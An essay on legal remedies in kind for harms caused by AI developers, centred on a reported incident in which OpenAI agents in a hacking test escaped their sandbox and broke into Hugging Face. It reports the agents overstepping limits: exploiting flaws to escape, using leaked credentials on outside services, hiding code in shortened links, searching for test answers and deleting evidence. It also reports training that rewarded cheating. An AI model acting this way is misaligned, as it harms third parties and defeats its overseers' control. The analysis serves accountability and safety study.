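# Restitution and in-kind remedies for harms caused by frontier AI developers

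## What is a remedy in kind, and how does it differ from damages?

When a company's AI system harms someone, the usual remedy is money. The company could also, or instead, hand over the record of what its system did, pay for defences against the next incident, or provide computing power and access to its models. Whether it should became a practical question in July 2026, after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for the agents' full traces and $100 million worth of computing power (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*).

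The law of remedies determines what the winner of a legal dispute gets. *Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019) defines a remedy broadly as anything a court can do for someone who has suffered harm or faces the threat of it. Damages, the familiar kind, are money paid to a victim to make up for a loss. A remedy in kind gives people goods, services, information or work rather than cash. It may still cost the wrongdoer money. For example, if a firm breaks a neighbour's pipe and pays a plumber to mend it, the firm has spent money but the neighbour receives a working pipe.

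### The main remedies in one example

Suppose a builder sends lorries across a farmer's field for a month without asking. The lorries crush a drain, which will cost £6,000 to replace, and flatten a crop that would have sold for £2,000. The short cut saves the builder £20,000 in fuel and wages.

Damages here come to £8,000. They are meant to return the plaintiff to her "rightful position", the one she would have been in if the wrong had not happened. Lemley and Casey take the phrase from the remedies scholar Douglas Laycock.

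An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something. Usually it forbids something, such as the builder driving his lorries onto the field. Less often it requires an action, such as relaying the drain. A builder who ignores the order risks punishment for contempt of court.

Lawyers use "restitution" for two different things. It can mean restoring what was harmed, so the builder puts the field back as it was. It can also mean giving up the gain from a wrong, so the builder hands over what he made, regardless of how much the farmer lost. An order to surrender such a profit is usually called disgorgement. It would cost the builder £20,000 and leave the farmer £12,000 better off than damages would. Lemley and Casey accept that such a windfall can follow, and explain that the law tolerates it because letting the wrongdoer keep the money seems worse.

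### Gains from other people's data

Claimants have already sought gain-based restitution from AI developers over training data. *Unjust enrichment as a remedy for AI's unauthorised use of protected data* (Li and Lee, 2026) argues that people whose books, voices or personal details went into a model without permission should be able to claim what the developer gained. This approach is attractive mostly because it is easier to prove. An author may struggle to show which sales she lost because of a model, but can more easily show that the developer never paid a licence fee. A court would ask whether the developer gained, whether the gain came at the claimant's expense, whether it was unjust (for example, because the claimant did not consent), and whether the developer has a defence.

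American courts have often dismissed unjust enrichment claims early. They tend to hold that copyright law already covers unauthorised copying and so displaces any separate claim for the gain. In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, which voice actors brought over synthetic copies of their voices, a New York federal judge dismissed the unjust enrichment claim in 2025 because the state's publicity statute covered the same ground. The plaintiff in *Millette v. OpenAI* took a different approach and pleaded unjust enrichment without a copyright claim. English law, by contrast, allows both claims together.

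Li and Lee present a claim for developers' gains partly as a way to avoid the dispute over whether training on unlicensed data is lawful. That seems too hopeful, because they accept that if American courts treat such training as fair use, an exception to copyright, developers could raise the same point as a defence to this claim. The amount owed would also be hard to calculate, because a model draws on an enormous and changing body of material and there is no settled method for working out how much of its value came from one novelist. Li and Lee call for lawyers and computer scientists to research this problem.

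A gain-based remedy looks even weaker for a break-in. A developer whose model escapes and attacks another company has apparently made no profit to surrender, whereas one that trains on a novel keeps something of value.

### Restoration first or money first

Legal systems disagree about which of these remedies a victim should get by default.

German law begins with repair. Section 249 of the Civil Code (the *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*, or BGB), in the English translation that Germany's Federal Ministry of Justice provides, obliges a person who is liable in damages to "restore the position that would exist" if the harmful event had not occurred. (The translation uses "damages" for the whole duty, repair included.) So the builder owes the farmer a drain. The Code then lets money in by several doors:

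- For injury to a person or damage to a thing, the victim may demand the cost of repair in place of the repair. The farmer can take £6,000 and hire someone she trusts more.
- Under section 250, the victim may set a reasonable deadline for restoration and claim money once it has passed.
- Under section 251, the wrongdoer owes money where restoration is impossible or falls short, and may choose to pay money where restoration would be disproportionately expensive. Vets' bills get special treatment: treating an injured animal is not disproportionate merely because it costs far more than the animal is worth.

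International law also starts from restoration in kind. Its leading case concerns a factory at Chorzów in Upper Silesia, which Poland had expropriated in breach of a 1922 convention with Germany. Mendelson (1985), in *Compensation for Expropriation*, stresses that the decision depended on that breach. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in 1928 that a state in the wrong must do what it can to "wipe out all the consequences" of its act (quoted in *Revisiting the Chorzów Factory Standard of Reparation*). That meant restoration in kind or, failing that, payment of what restoration would have been worth. Both governments agreed that nobody could restore the factory, so the dispute moved on to its value. Experts began an enquiry, but Germany and Poland settled before it was finished, and the Permanent Court of International Justice (1929) only recorded the settlement.

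The International Law Commission (2001), the United Nations body that drafts and codifies international law, put restitution (in the sense of restoration) first among the forms of reparation in its articles on state responsibility. Compensation in money and "satisfaction", such as an apology, come after it. The responsible state must make restitution unless doing so is materially impossible or would impose a burden out of all proportion to the benefit. Legal or administrative inconvenience is not an excuse. In most circumstances, however, the injured state may choose money instead.

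The Commission also had to decide what situation a victim should be restored to. The narrow definition is the situation before the wrong, which for the farmer means a field with a sound drain. The broad definition is the situation that would exist now if the wrong had never happened, which includes the money from the crop. Lawyers measure a full remedy against this second situation. The Commission chose the narrow definition for restitution because a tribunal can apply it without guessing what would have happened, and left losses such as the crop to compensation. Section 249 of the German Code uses the broad definition.

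Not every tribunal has agreed that restoration comes first. A United Nations document on state responsibility contrasts Chorzów with the *Russian Indemnity* award of 1912, in which the arbitrators held that all state responsibility "is finally valued in money".

The common law of England and the United States generally starts from damages. Lemley and Casey describe them as the normal means of compensation, with injunctions and gain-based remedies used for particular purposes. A claimant who wants something other than money has to persuade a judge that money would be inadequate, and the law limits what the judge may then order.

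In practice the two traditions are closer than their starting points suggest, since a German farmer and an English one may both receive money. If the victim wants repair instead, a German wrongdoer who would rather pay must show that repair is impossible or disproportionate, while in England the victim must explain why money is not enough. This difference matters most for things that money cannot buy elsewhere. Hugging Face could spend damages on computing power from many suppliers, but only OpenAI can supply the complete traces of its agents.

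### Who can enforce a remedy

A remedy is worth little if nobody can make the wrongdoer deliver it, and that depends on how it came about.

A court order follows a judgment or an interim ruling. The party who won it can return to court if the other side fails to comply, and the judge can punish disobedience as contempt. A consent decree begins as a settlement between two sides, one of them often a government agency, and a court enters the agreed terms as its own order. Either side can then ask the court to enforce those terms, and disobedience can again be punished as contempt. The defendant can usually settle without admitting fault, and the terms can go further than what a judge might have ordered without the agreement.

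A private settlement is a contract. If the builder promises the farmer a new drain and never installs it, the farmer can sue for breach, but the neighbour downhill whose field also floods generally cannot. The court may play no part in the settlement, or may only note that the parties have settled, as in the Chorzów case.

A company may also make a voluntary gesture, such as announcing that it will publish a report or donate computing power. Usually nobody can enforce the announcement. If the company cuts the amount or delays, the people who were counting on it can do little except complain in public. Constantin noted that Delangue's requests were not a lawsuit, and OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July 2026. Anything it gave in response would have been a settlement or a voluntary gesture.

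### The remedies and who would receive them

Three in-kind remedies recur in the argument over harm from advanced AI.

The first is releasing the forensic record, which consists of the logs, agent traces, messages and system data that show what an AI system did in an incident. An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision, and its trace is the record of those steps. Delangue asked for the traces so that "the entire research community" could study them.

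Funding defences means paying for work that makes similar attacks harder, such as finding and fixing flaws in widely used software. Although the developer pays money, this counts as a remedy in kind because the money goes to the people doing the work rather than to the victim as compensation.

The developer may also provide compute, meaning processing capacity for training or running AI models, or access to the models themselves. Access can take the form of usage credits, a prepaid allowance that companies usually value at list price. It can also take the form of trusted access, a programme that gives vetted defenders models with fewer restrictions on security work. Delangue's second request was for $100 million of computing resources to help build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

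Any of these can go to the victim, to other defenders (companies, researchers and volunteers who protect systems the incident didn't affect), or to the public. The choice of recipient matters legally because damages and restoration both go from a wrongdoer to the person wronged, as does a remedy under Lemley and Casey's definition. Neither of Delangue's requests fits this pattern neatly, since published traces would serve researchers everywhere and the compute was for Hugging Face's community of developers, though the company would presumably benefit too.

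Neither request is restitution in the sense of restoring what was lost. Hugging Face did not lose $100 million of compute in the break-in, and it never owned the traces of OpenAI's agents. The International Law Commission lists documents among the things a state may have to return, but it means documents that the state took. It also warns that when there is no person, property or territory to return, restitution should not give the injured party more than it would have had if the other side had met its obligations. Even the legal traditions that put restoration first therefore support these requests only indirectly, so the requests have to be justified by what they would achieve.

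### Three purposes

Compensation is the most familiar purpose. It succeeds if the victim ends up where she would have been without the harm, as the farmer does with £8,000.

The same £8,000 fails as a deterrent, because the builder saved £20,000 and is still £12,000 ahead, so he has every reason to do it again. Lemley and Casey call this the economic view of law, in which a remedy is a price that a rational firm pays when the conduct is worth more. Disgorgement removes the profit, but only if the builder always gets caught. If the farmer notices half the time, the builder expects to hand over £10,000 for each £20,000 he saves. Courts sometimes award more than the loss or the gain in order to punish. With an AI accident, nobody weighs up the break-in beforehand, so the remedy has to influence an earlier decision about how much the developer spends on containing and monitoring its systems.

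The third purpose is to prevent the harm from happening again. Lemley and Casey treat deterrence as one means of prevention, but deterrence is not enough when a developer does not understand what its system did. Such a developer can pay a large sum and regret the harm without knowing what to fix. They describe engineers who were training a drone to fly towards the centre of a circle and found that, near the edge, it would turn and leave. An order to keep the drone inside would not have helped, since the engineers were already trying to do that. They eventually found the cause in their own conduct during the tests. Each time the drone had strayed outside, they had switched it off and someone had carried it back into the circle, so it had learned that leaving was the quickest way to get closer to the centre.

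## What have AI developers done so far for those their systems harmed?

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. In the test, ExploitGym, a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a piece of software. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's statement (2026), published on 21 July and updated the following week, the models were working in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment with no direct connection to the internet. They got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI ran inside its research network, and then searched Hugging Face for the test's answers.

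### From the break-in to the admission

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using language models that separate real security alarms from noise. Its staff then closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials (passwords and digital keys) that the intruder had taken. On 16 July, the company told its users in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had run the whole attack, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events.

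The company had also reported the attack to law enforcement. Delangue later said, in an interview recorded in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), that it had to tell both the authorities and the public. It is unclear what the authorities did with the report. Forlini (2026) could not get a comment from the FBI for *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

On 16 July, Hugging Face still did not know whose agent had attacked it. Somebody might have tricked a commercial model into attacking, or might have used an open model, which anyone can download. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had exposed OpenAI's data.

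According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, it took records from both OpenAI and Hugging Face to establish the source of the incident. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity inside its research network. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service, and they warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the same account on the outside service.

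OpenAI made its admission on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended. Its headline said the two companies had partnered to address a security incident, and the text closed with a friendly quotation from Delangue. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, called the statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*

The admission also made OpenAI look quicker than it had been. OpenAI stated that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which is true of the alert on 19 July, but by then Hugging Face had stopped the attack and announced it. The August report is more candid, and it goes back much further:

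- In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another through a channel that OpenAI had never intended, and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm that responders traced to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out a server. OpenAI cleaned up, blocked the routes it knew about, and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet a day later.

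OpenAI conceded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary released with the technical report, that some of these signals should have prompted an earlier response. This matters for the argument over remedies because a company that missed several warnings can't easily present the break-in as bad luck.

### What Hugging Face lost

Hugging Face gave no figure for its losses in its disclosure of 16 July. It reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that it was still checking whether customers' or partners' data was affected. It had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. Its known costs were for the clean-up, which involved staff working around the clock, outside forensic specialists, rebuilt machines and new credentials. Monetary damages suit such losses quite well, since a company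 can document most of them with invoices and timesheets.

OpenAI's technical report describes a deeper intrusion. The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face. They took full control of at least one machine, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of others, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging system. The harm from this intrusion is much harder to measure, because the owner of copied confidential code still has a working version and may never learn whether the copying did any damage. OpenAI could delete its own copies, but the agents had also put some of what they took on public websites.

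Some of the losses fell on Hugging Face's users. The agents got in using users' credentials that were exposed on the internet, including 14 that an agent found in a public dataset. Once inside, they downloaded a private 731-megabyte file from one user's account and copied rows from private datasets into public ones. Hugging Face advised all its users to change their access tokens as a precaution. A private settlement between the two companies would not help these users unless the companies chose to include them.

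### What Delangue asked for

Delangue posted his demands on X on 25 July. He had just met OpenAI executives and put the same requests to them, ITPro reported.

Hugging Face's CEO asked OpenAI to "release the traces from the 'rogue' agents" and to commit "$100 million worth of computing power", but did not ask for cash. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) adds that the Hugging Face community was to build its defences "with the best open and closed models", so the request may have covered access to OpenAI's models as well as computing power.

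His general reason was that the first attack by an autonomous agent was unprecedented and deserved an unprecedented response. He was more specific in the CBS interview on 2 August, arguing that without the traces, which would show both the engineers' instructions and the agents' steps, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether a person, the surrounding system or the AI was at fault. He wanted every company whose agents carry out a cyberattack to be required to disclose such traces.

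The case for compute rests on Delangue's view that the world is safer when attackers and defenders have tools of similar strength, and that keeping the best models closed leaves defenders weak. His company's experience seemed to support this, since commercial models had refused much of the work of analysing the attack and it had turned to an open one. This is a reasonable argument for giving defenders more computing power, but it doesn't explain why Hugging Face's community in particular should receive it or why the right amount is $100 million.

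Delangue chose not to sue. Asked about the compute on CNN on 31 July, he spoke of "good conversations" with OpenAI and called it a good partner from before the break-in. Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, thought he was hinting that his company was too small to fight a leading AI developer in court. The legal case may also have been uncertain, as Hutchins pointed out that the law on hacking depends on whether someone did it knowingly.

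In the CBS interview, Delangue insisted that such attacks had to stay illegal and that companies had to answer for their agents, or everyone would end up under attack all the time. But he was forgiving about this attack, which he thought resulted from engineers' mistakes. He compared OpenAI's agents to a dishwasher, which people leave to run by itself but which will flood the kitchen if somebody loads it with the wrong product. Seeing the attack as a mistake is an odd basis for demanding $100 million, but a fairly good reason for wanting to see the traces.

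### Whose fault was it?

Some security researchers thought the incident was more ordinary than Delangue claimed. TechSpot reported that they blamed human error, particularly a badly configured test environment that OpenAI may not have isolated properly. If they were right, the whole industry had less reason to respond. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* disagreed, describing the break-in as the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI system designing and carrying out an attack of this kind. It complained that few people seemed ready to face the implications.

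The August documents contain evidence for both sides. On the side of ordinary error, many of OpenAI's research jobs shared a single credential for the software that the agents exploited. OpenAI also has monitors that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run them on this test. When it later ran its current monitors on the records, it found that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. On the other side, the agents found several flaws that the software's maker didn't know about, and they pooled their discoveries across separate runs of the test. Better settings would have helped, but an engineer checking the configuration beforehand could not have found all of this.

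If OpenAI was simply careless, Hugging Face has a stronger claim to its clean-up costs, because carelessness is the usual reason for making someone pay. But the request for compute is weaker, since one laboratory's badly set up test gives other companies little reason to need $100 million of new defences.

A critic could also argue that Hugging Face was unprepared, and the company's own disclosure contains some evidence for this. A malicious dataset could run code on its machines in two ways. The intruder spread through its systems over a weekend, and the company later changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. It also advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, because it had been locked out of commercial models during this one.

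This seems a poor reason to deny Hugging Face a remedy. Hugging Face had discovered and contained the attack before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. A judge might reduce damages because the victim was careless about security, but that carelessness has no bearing on whether researchers should see the traces.

### What OpenAI gave

| Remedy | What happened | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Help with the post-mortem | OpenAI contributed to the technical timeline that Hugging Face published on 27 July | Hugging Face and other defenders |
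| Trusted access | OpenAI had admitted Hugging Face to the programme by 21 July | Hugging Face |
| Reports of flaws to vendors | OpenAI reported the flaws its agents had exploited to JFrog, which makes the software | JFrog and its customers |
| Technical report | OpenAI published it on 26 August | Anyone |
| Outside investigation | METR published its findings on 26 August | Anyone |
| Complete traces (demanded) | OpenAI published excerpts on 26 August | Researchers, to a limited extent |
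| $100 million of compute (demanded) | The companies were still talking on 31 July | Nobody yet at that date |

Delangue's demands did little to bring about the actions in the first four rows. Before he made them, OpenAI had already let Hugging Face into its trusted access programme and begun investigating with it. The technical report was also already expected. AI executives were pressing for details, and OpenAI had promised to publish its findings, without giving a date. Fortune (2026) reported that statement on 24 July, the day before Delangue's post.

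The help with the post-mortem was useful but slow to become visible. Forlini read Hugging Face's account in a 23-page printout, while OpenAI published only a seven-bullet update that week. In that update, however, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had escaped through JFrog's Artifactory. Hugging Face's account did not include this detail, which any other company running Artifactory needed to know.

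OpenAI probably gave up little by granting trusted access, which should have been useful to Hugging Face's security team. The access also introduced Hugging Face, a prominent advocate of open models, to OpenAI's product.

The technical report answered much of Delangue's question about where the fault lay. OpenAI found human failings, chiefly the missed warnings, and technical faults in the software. It also traced part of the trouble to the training of the main model involved, an internal research prototype. Training had rewarded the prototype's attempts to cheat by probing the systems around it, and these attempts had become more frequent as training went on. The test made things worse, because ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. The agents had no good way to give up on a task, so they kept looking for other ways to finish it. Those 198 tasks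 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

OpenAI's summary includes short extracts from the traces. In one, an agent noted that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized", then reasoned its way back to pursuing its goal. In others, agents declined to take part. Delangue wanted people to see this kind of material, but OpenAI chose the extracts, so readers can't tell how often agents hesitated or what usually happened when they did.

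*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, provided a partial check. Two METR staff and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the agents' conduct with OpenAI's cooperation. The terms of the investigation greatly affect how far anyone can rely on the result.

A small group of researchers then recovered part of the record without OpenAI's help. The agents had smuggled code out of the sandbox by hiding fragments of it in web links, which they created with a public link-shortening service. The researchers scanned millions of these links, joined the fragments and decoded more than 80,000 pieces of attack code. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September, reports that the agents had searched Hugging Face's internal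 Slack messages for information about the test and had tried to delete evidence of what they had done. Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched what it had found in its own investigation.

The recovered code can't replace the traces, because it lacks the engineers' instructions and most of the agents' reasoning. But it does show that the clean-up had been incomplete. The links held Hugging Face keys and other sensitive data, and they had stayed on the public internet for more than two months. The keys no longer worked, because Hugging Face had revoked them in July. Hugging Face also knew that the attackers had used link shorteners, but it had not known about this set of links. OpenAI held the agents' logs and was presumably in the best position to find the links. Tracking down everything the agents left behind would also have been a remedy in kind, and arguably one more closely related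 to the harm than $100 million of compute.

A victim may not want the whole record released. Hugging Face asked the researchers to remove details of its infrastructure and its users' names before publishing, and they did. So the "complete" traces would probably have had parts missing even if OpenAI had agreed to everything.

### The compute, and a change of owner

Novak wrote on 31 July that it was unclear whether OpenAI would ever provide the compute. On 3 September, Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji* that Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI developers rely on, had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. The compute Delangue had asked for was worth less than 1% of that price.

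Forlini suspects that the break-in helped bring about the sale by making Hugging Face better known. Nobody has shown this, and Delangue gave other reasons for the sale. If it is true, the attack may have left Hugging Face's owners richer, which would weaken the argument that the company needs compensation.

The victim's wealth is less of a problem for the argument that OpenAI should pay for the risk it created, since a deterrent works the same way whether the victim is rich or poor. Delangue had also asked for the compute on behalf of a community. Hugging Face has 18 million individual users, many of whom build things there without pay. Eric Hartford, who created an open model called Dolphin, complained to Forlini that Hugging Face had never found a way for people like him to earn money from their work. Benefits to Hugging Face's shareholders don't automatically reach its users, and neither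 would $100 million of compute if OpenAI simply gave it to the company.

### What OpenAI spent on itself

The most expensive part of OpenAI's response was probably the work on its own systems. It shut down the research prototype and locked away its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It paused reinforcement learning, one stage of training, for the models it was preparing to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. Staff moved from other projects to security and safety. OpenAI now requires that the reasoning of any model as capable as those in the incident be monitored whenever it uses tools in training or tests. When one of the most serious alerts goes off, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm. OpenAI described the cost and the delay to its research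 as significant.

Hugging Face received none of this, but the measures serve the third purpose of a remedy, preventing a repetition, better than a payment would have. They are voluntary, however, so Hugging Face could do little if OpenAI relaxed them next year.

### The other companies involved

OpenAI disclosed on 28 July that its agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. The agents used one of the four accounts to relay the attack and another to store data, and only read from the remaining two. OpenAI did not name the services but promised to notify their owners directly. It offered nothing else in that statement.

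One affected company, Modal Labs, which rents out computing power, identified itself and confirmed that an agent had been active on its platform. Hugging Face later clarified that the agent had taken over an application that one of Modal's customers was running there and had left open to anyone on the internet, but had not broken into Modal's own infrastructure. A prompt warning was worth having for that customer, because it could then secure the application. In the technical report, OpenAI referred to another service only as "Organization 1". The agents had used an account there to store stolen credentials and attack code. OpenAI saved copies of the publicly accessible files as evidence and arranged for the originals to be removed.

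JFrog got the most practical help. OpenAI first reported a flaw in Artifactory to JFrog on 6 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, and afterwards reported the others that its agents and its own review had found. The two companies worked together to reproduce the problems and test the fixes. Willison (2026) noted that the release notes for the corrected version credit OpenAI with eight vulnerabilities. The update makes every company that installs it safer, including OpenAI, which had been running the same software.

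Others had to wait longer. Three of the people who recovered the attack code work at Parse, a startup. They learned on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had tried to use Parse's product in June, and they came across the links while looking into this.

Anthropic faced the same problem that summer, after its models breached three organisations. Delangue cited Anthropic in the CBS interview as evidence that OpenAI was not a special case. By early September, Anthropic had paused some of its training in response, according to Fortune coverage listed in Forlini's newsletter. Like OpenAI's pause, this may protect future victims, but it does not repair the harm to the three organisations.

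### A larger sample

*What Comes After Harm?* (Sijia Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,060 AI incidents and sorted the responses by whether they aimed to acknowledge the harm, attribute responsibility for it, provide a remedy, or change the system that produced it. The responses clustered in the early, mostly symbolic stages, and few reached accountability or structural reform.

OpenAI has done better than that. It publicly accepted that its models were responsible, though only after Hugging Face had announced the attack, and it made real sacrifices to change how it trains and tests them. It has done less to remedy the harm to those injured. It gave them warnings, technical information and, in Hugging Face's case, access to its models. OpenAI chose these remedies itself and gave up little to provide them.

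## When does repair in kind work better than money?

OpenAI could have made amends to Hugging Face more simply by asking what the clean-up had cost and paying for it. Any remedy in kind has to improve on that, which is harder than it sounds.

### The case for money

Victims usually know what they need better than a court or the wrongdoer does, and cash lets them buy it. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, ask why a society would entitle people to particular goods rather than to money, unless it thinks it knows better than they do what is good for them and for everyone else. A cash payment is also easy to check against the loss. If Hugging Face had spent $3 million on the clean-up and received $3 million, anybody could see that the two matched, but nobody can compare a place in a trusted access programme with the loss in this way.

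The other argument concerns deterrence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safeguard would cut a company's yearly chance of causing a $50 million harm by ten percentage points, preventing $5 million of expected harm a year. If the company has to pay $50 million whenever the harm occurs, the safeguard also saves it $5 million a year in expected damages, so it will buy the safeguard if it costs less than that and not otherwise. Damages below $50 million would lead the company to skip some safeguards worth having, and damages above $50 million would lead it to buy some that cost more than the harm they prevent.

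A regulator can require established precautions, but a company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to look for new ones. This incentive doesn't depend on a regulator knowing which safeguards exist. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, considers this a large advantage in AI, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe.

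Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists the generous assumptions the argument depends on: companies are rational and fully informed, markets have no other failures, and courts work properly. The company must also have enough money to pay.

### Charging for a near miss

Money damages do little to deter the largest harms, because nobody would be able to collect them. Weil calls a risk uninsurable if the catastrophe would bankrupt whoever caused it or disrupt society so badly that the courts stopped working. Weil's solution is still money, but the developer would pay it earlier, as punitive damages for a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse.

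Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It struggles to recruit people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its human supervisors and another AI that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying such a system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe, with average harm of $1 trillion. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

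Weil admits that American law makes punitive damages hard to win in AI cases. Courts normally award them only for malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could seldom prove. A lawyer for Hugging Face could point to the warnings that OpenAI missed, but would still have to show that missing them was reckless. Weil argues that state courts or legislatures could drop this requirement. Courts are also reluctant to award punitive damages that are many times the loss, and in Weil's example they are 200 times the loss.

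The risk estimate is even more troublesome. If the jury had put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02%, each participant would have received $2 million instead of $20 million, and it is hard to see what evidence would show which estimate was right. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk relies at least implicitly on such an estimate, and that a jury is better placed than a regulator to make one because it has seen a particular system fail.

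This is a fair reply, but a jury can learn from the failure only if it can find out what the system did. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior points out that courts can often establish fault without looking inside an AI system. For example, it may be enough to show that a self-driving car ran a red light. Weil's purpose requires more, because a jury would also have to know what the system was pursuing and what stopped it from doing worse. Even a remedy paid entirely in cash may therefore depend on the forensic record.

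Weil's arithmetic offers one possible justification for Delangue's figure, since a one in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe has an expected harm of $100 million. Delangue didn't make this argument, but it may be the best one available for a sum with no visible connection to Hugging Face's losses. However, it would support a payment of $100 million in cash, and someone would have to show that the break-in indicated a risk of that size.

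The proposal also works only if near misses happen. If a developer expects either no accident or a catastrophe, it has little to fear from punitive damages. It might even prevent the small, embarrassing accidents without reducing the large risk. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil acknowledged this danger and suggested that punitive damages should depend heavily on how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the risk of the catastrophe.

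Ordinary damages may cover less and less of the risk from AI. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, incidents seem to be becoming rarer relative to use, while the largest losses from a single incident seem to be growing. If little is done about the worst risks, rare disasters could come to account for most of the expected loss. Weil's proposal targets this risk. Providing services to the victim of a small accident would not address it unless those services cost the developer a comparable amount.

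### When only the wrongdoer has it

Money is much less useful if the victim can't buy what she needs. Calabresi and Melamed observe that giving people money instead of a good they can't practically buy prevents them from having the good.

Economists have examined this problem most closely in contract law, where the alternative to damages is specific performance, a court order to keep a promise rather than pay for breaking it. Ulen (1984), in *The Efficiency of Specific Performance*, gives the example of a seller who agrees to sell a house for $100,000 to a buyer who values it at $115,000. Before the sale closes, someone else offers $125,000.

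The house should go to the second buyer, who values it most. Damages can achieve this. The seller pays the first buyer $15,000 for the lost bargain, sells to the second, and still ends up $10,000 better off. But the court has to know that the first buyer valued the house at $115,000. If it guesses $105,000, she loses $10,000. Specific performance avoids the guess because the first buyer can either insist on the house and resell it, or name a price for releasing the seller. Ulen concludes that courts should order performance routinely, because two people who already have a contract can usually bargain more cheaply than a court can resolve their dispute.

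Two earlier articles disagreed about how widely courts should order performance instead of damages. Anthony Kronman (1978) defended the common law's practice of ordering performance mainly for unique goods. Almost everything has some substitute, but when similar things are rarely sold, a court has little evidence of what one is worth and is likely to get the damages wrong. Alan Schwartz (1979) argued that performance should be available much more widely. A lawsuit for performance can be slow, and a resentful seller may do the job badly, so victims have good reasons to prefer money if it would really compensate them. If a victim asks for performance anyway, money is probably not enough.

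Dagan and Heller (2023), in *Specific Performance*, defend roughly what common-law courts already do, but on different grounds. They think people should remain free to change their plans after making a promise, so money should be the ordinary remedy, with an exception for unique goods. Shavell (2006), in *Specific Performance Versus Damages for Breach of Contract*, argues instead that people contracting for goods not yet produced would tend to prefer damages, because production might turn out to be very expensive. For property that already exists, they would often prefer performance.

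OpenAI had not promised Hugging Face anything, so these arguments don't apply directly, but the reasons behind them still help to distinguish Delangue's two requests, for traces and for compute. The traces already exist, only OpenAI has them, and a court could hardly work out what they are worth to people who haven't read them. Compute, by contrast, is a service that a supplier has to keep producing.

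Schwartz's argument concerns victims who want what the other side promised them, so it may not extend to Delangue's request for compute instead of cash. Someone who asks for a thing they never had, and perhaps for more than they lost, may simply want it, even if money would fully compensate them.

### Shared losses and losses without a price

Calabresi and Melamed distinguish two ways the law can protect what people have. Under a property rule, anyone who wants to take something must first agree on a price with its owner. Under a liability rule, someone can take or destroy it and then pay a price that a court or official sets. Accident law relies on liability rules because a driver can't negotiate in advance with everyone she might hit.

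"Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability" illustrates how property rules can fail with the example of Guidacres, a tract of land with 1,000 owners. Each owner values their parcel at $8,000, so the land is worth $8 million to them in total. The 100,000 people in the neighbouring town would pay an average of $100 each to have a park there, or $10 million. Everyone could gain from a sale, but it may never happen because some owners will hold out for a bigger share of the $2 million surplus, and some townspeople will pretend not to care about parks so that their neighbours pay. A tax-funded compulsory purchase avoids both problems.

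Repair in kind can work better than money when the harm is to something many people share. Suppose a factory poisons the ground in a town's park, and cleaning it up would cost $8 million. If the factory paid each of the 100,000 townspeople $100, they would have enough between them to restore the park. But each would rather keep the $100 and let the others pay for the clean-up. Ordering the factory to clean up the ground, or paying someone whose job is to do it, would restore the park. Security flaws in software that thousands of companies use create a similar problem, though whether a developer should pay to protect companies it never harmed is a separate question.

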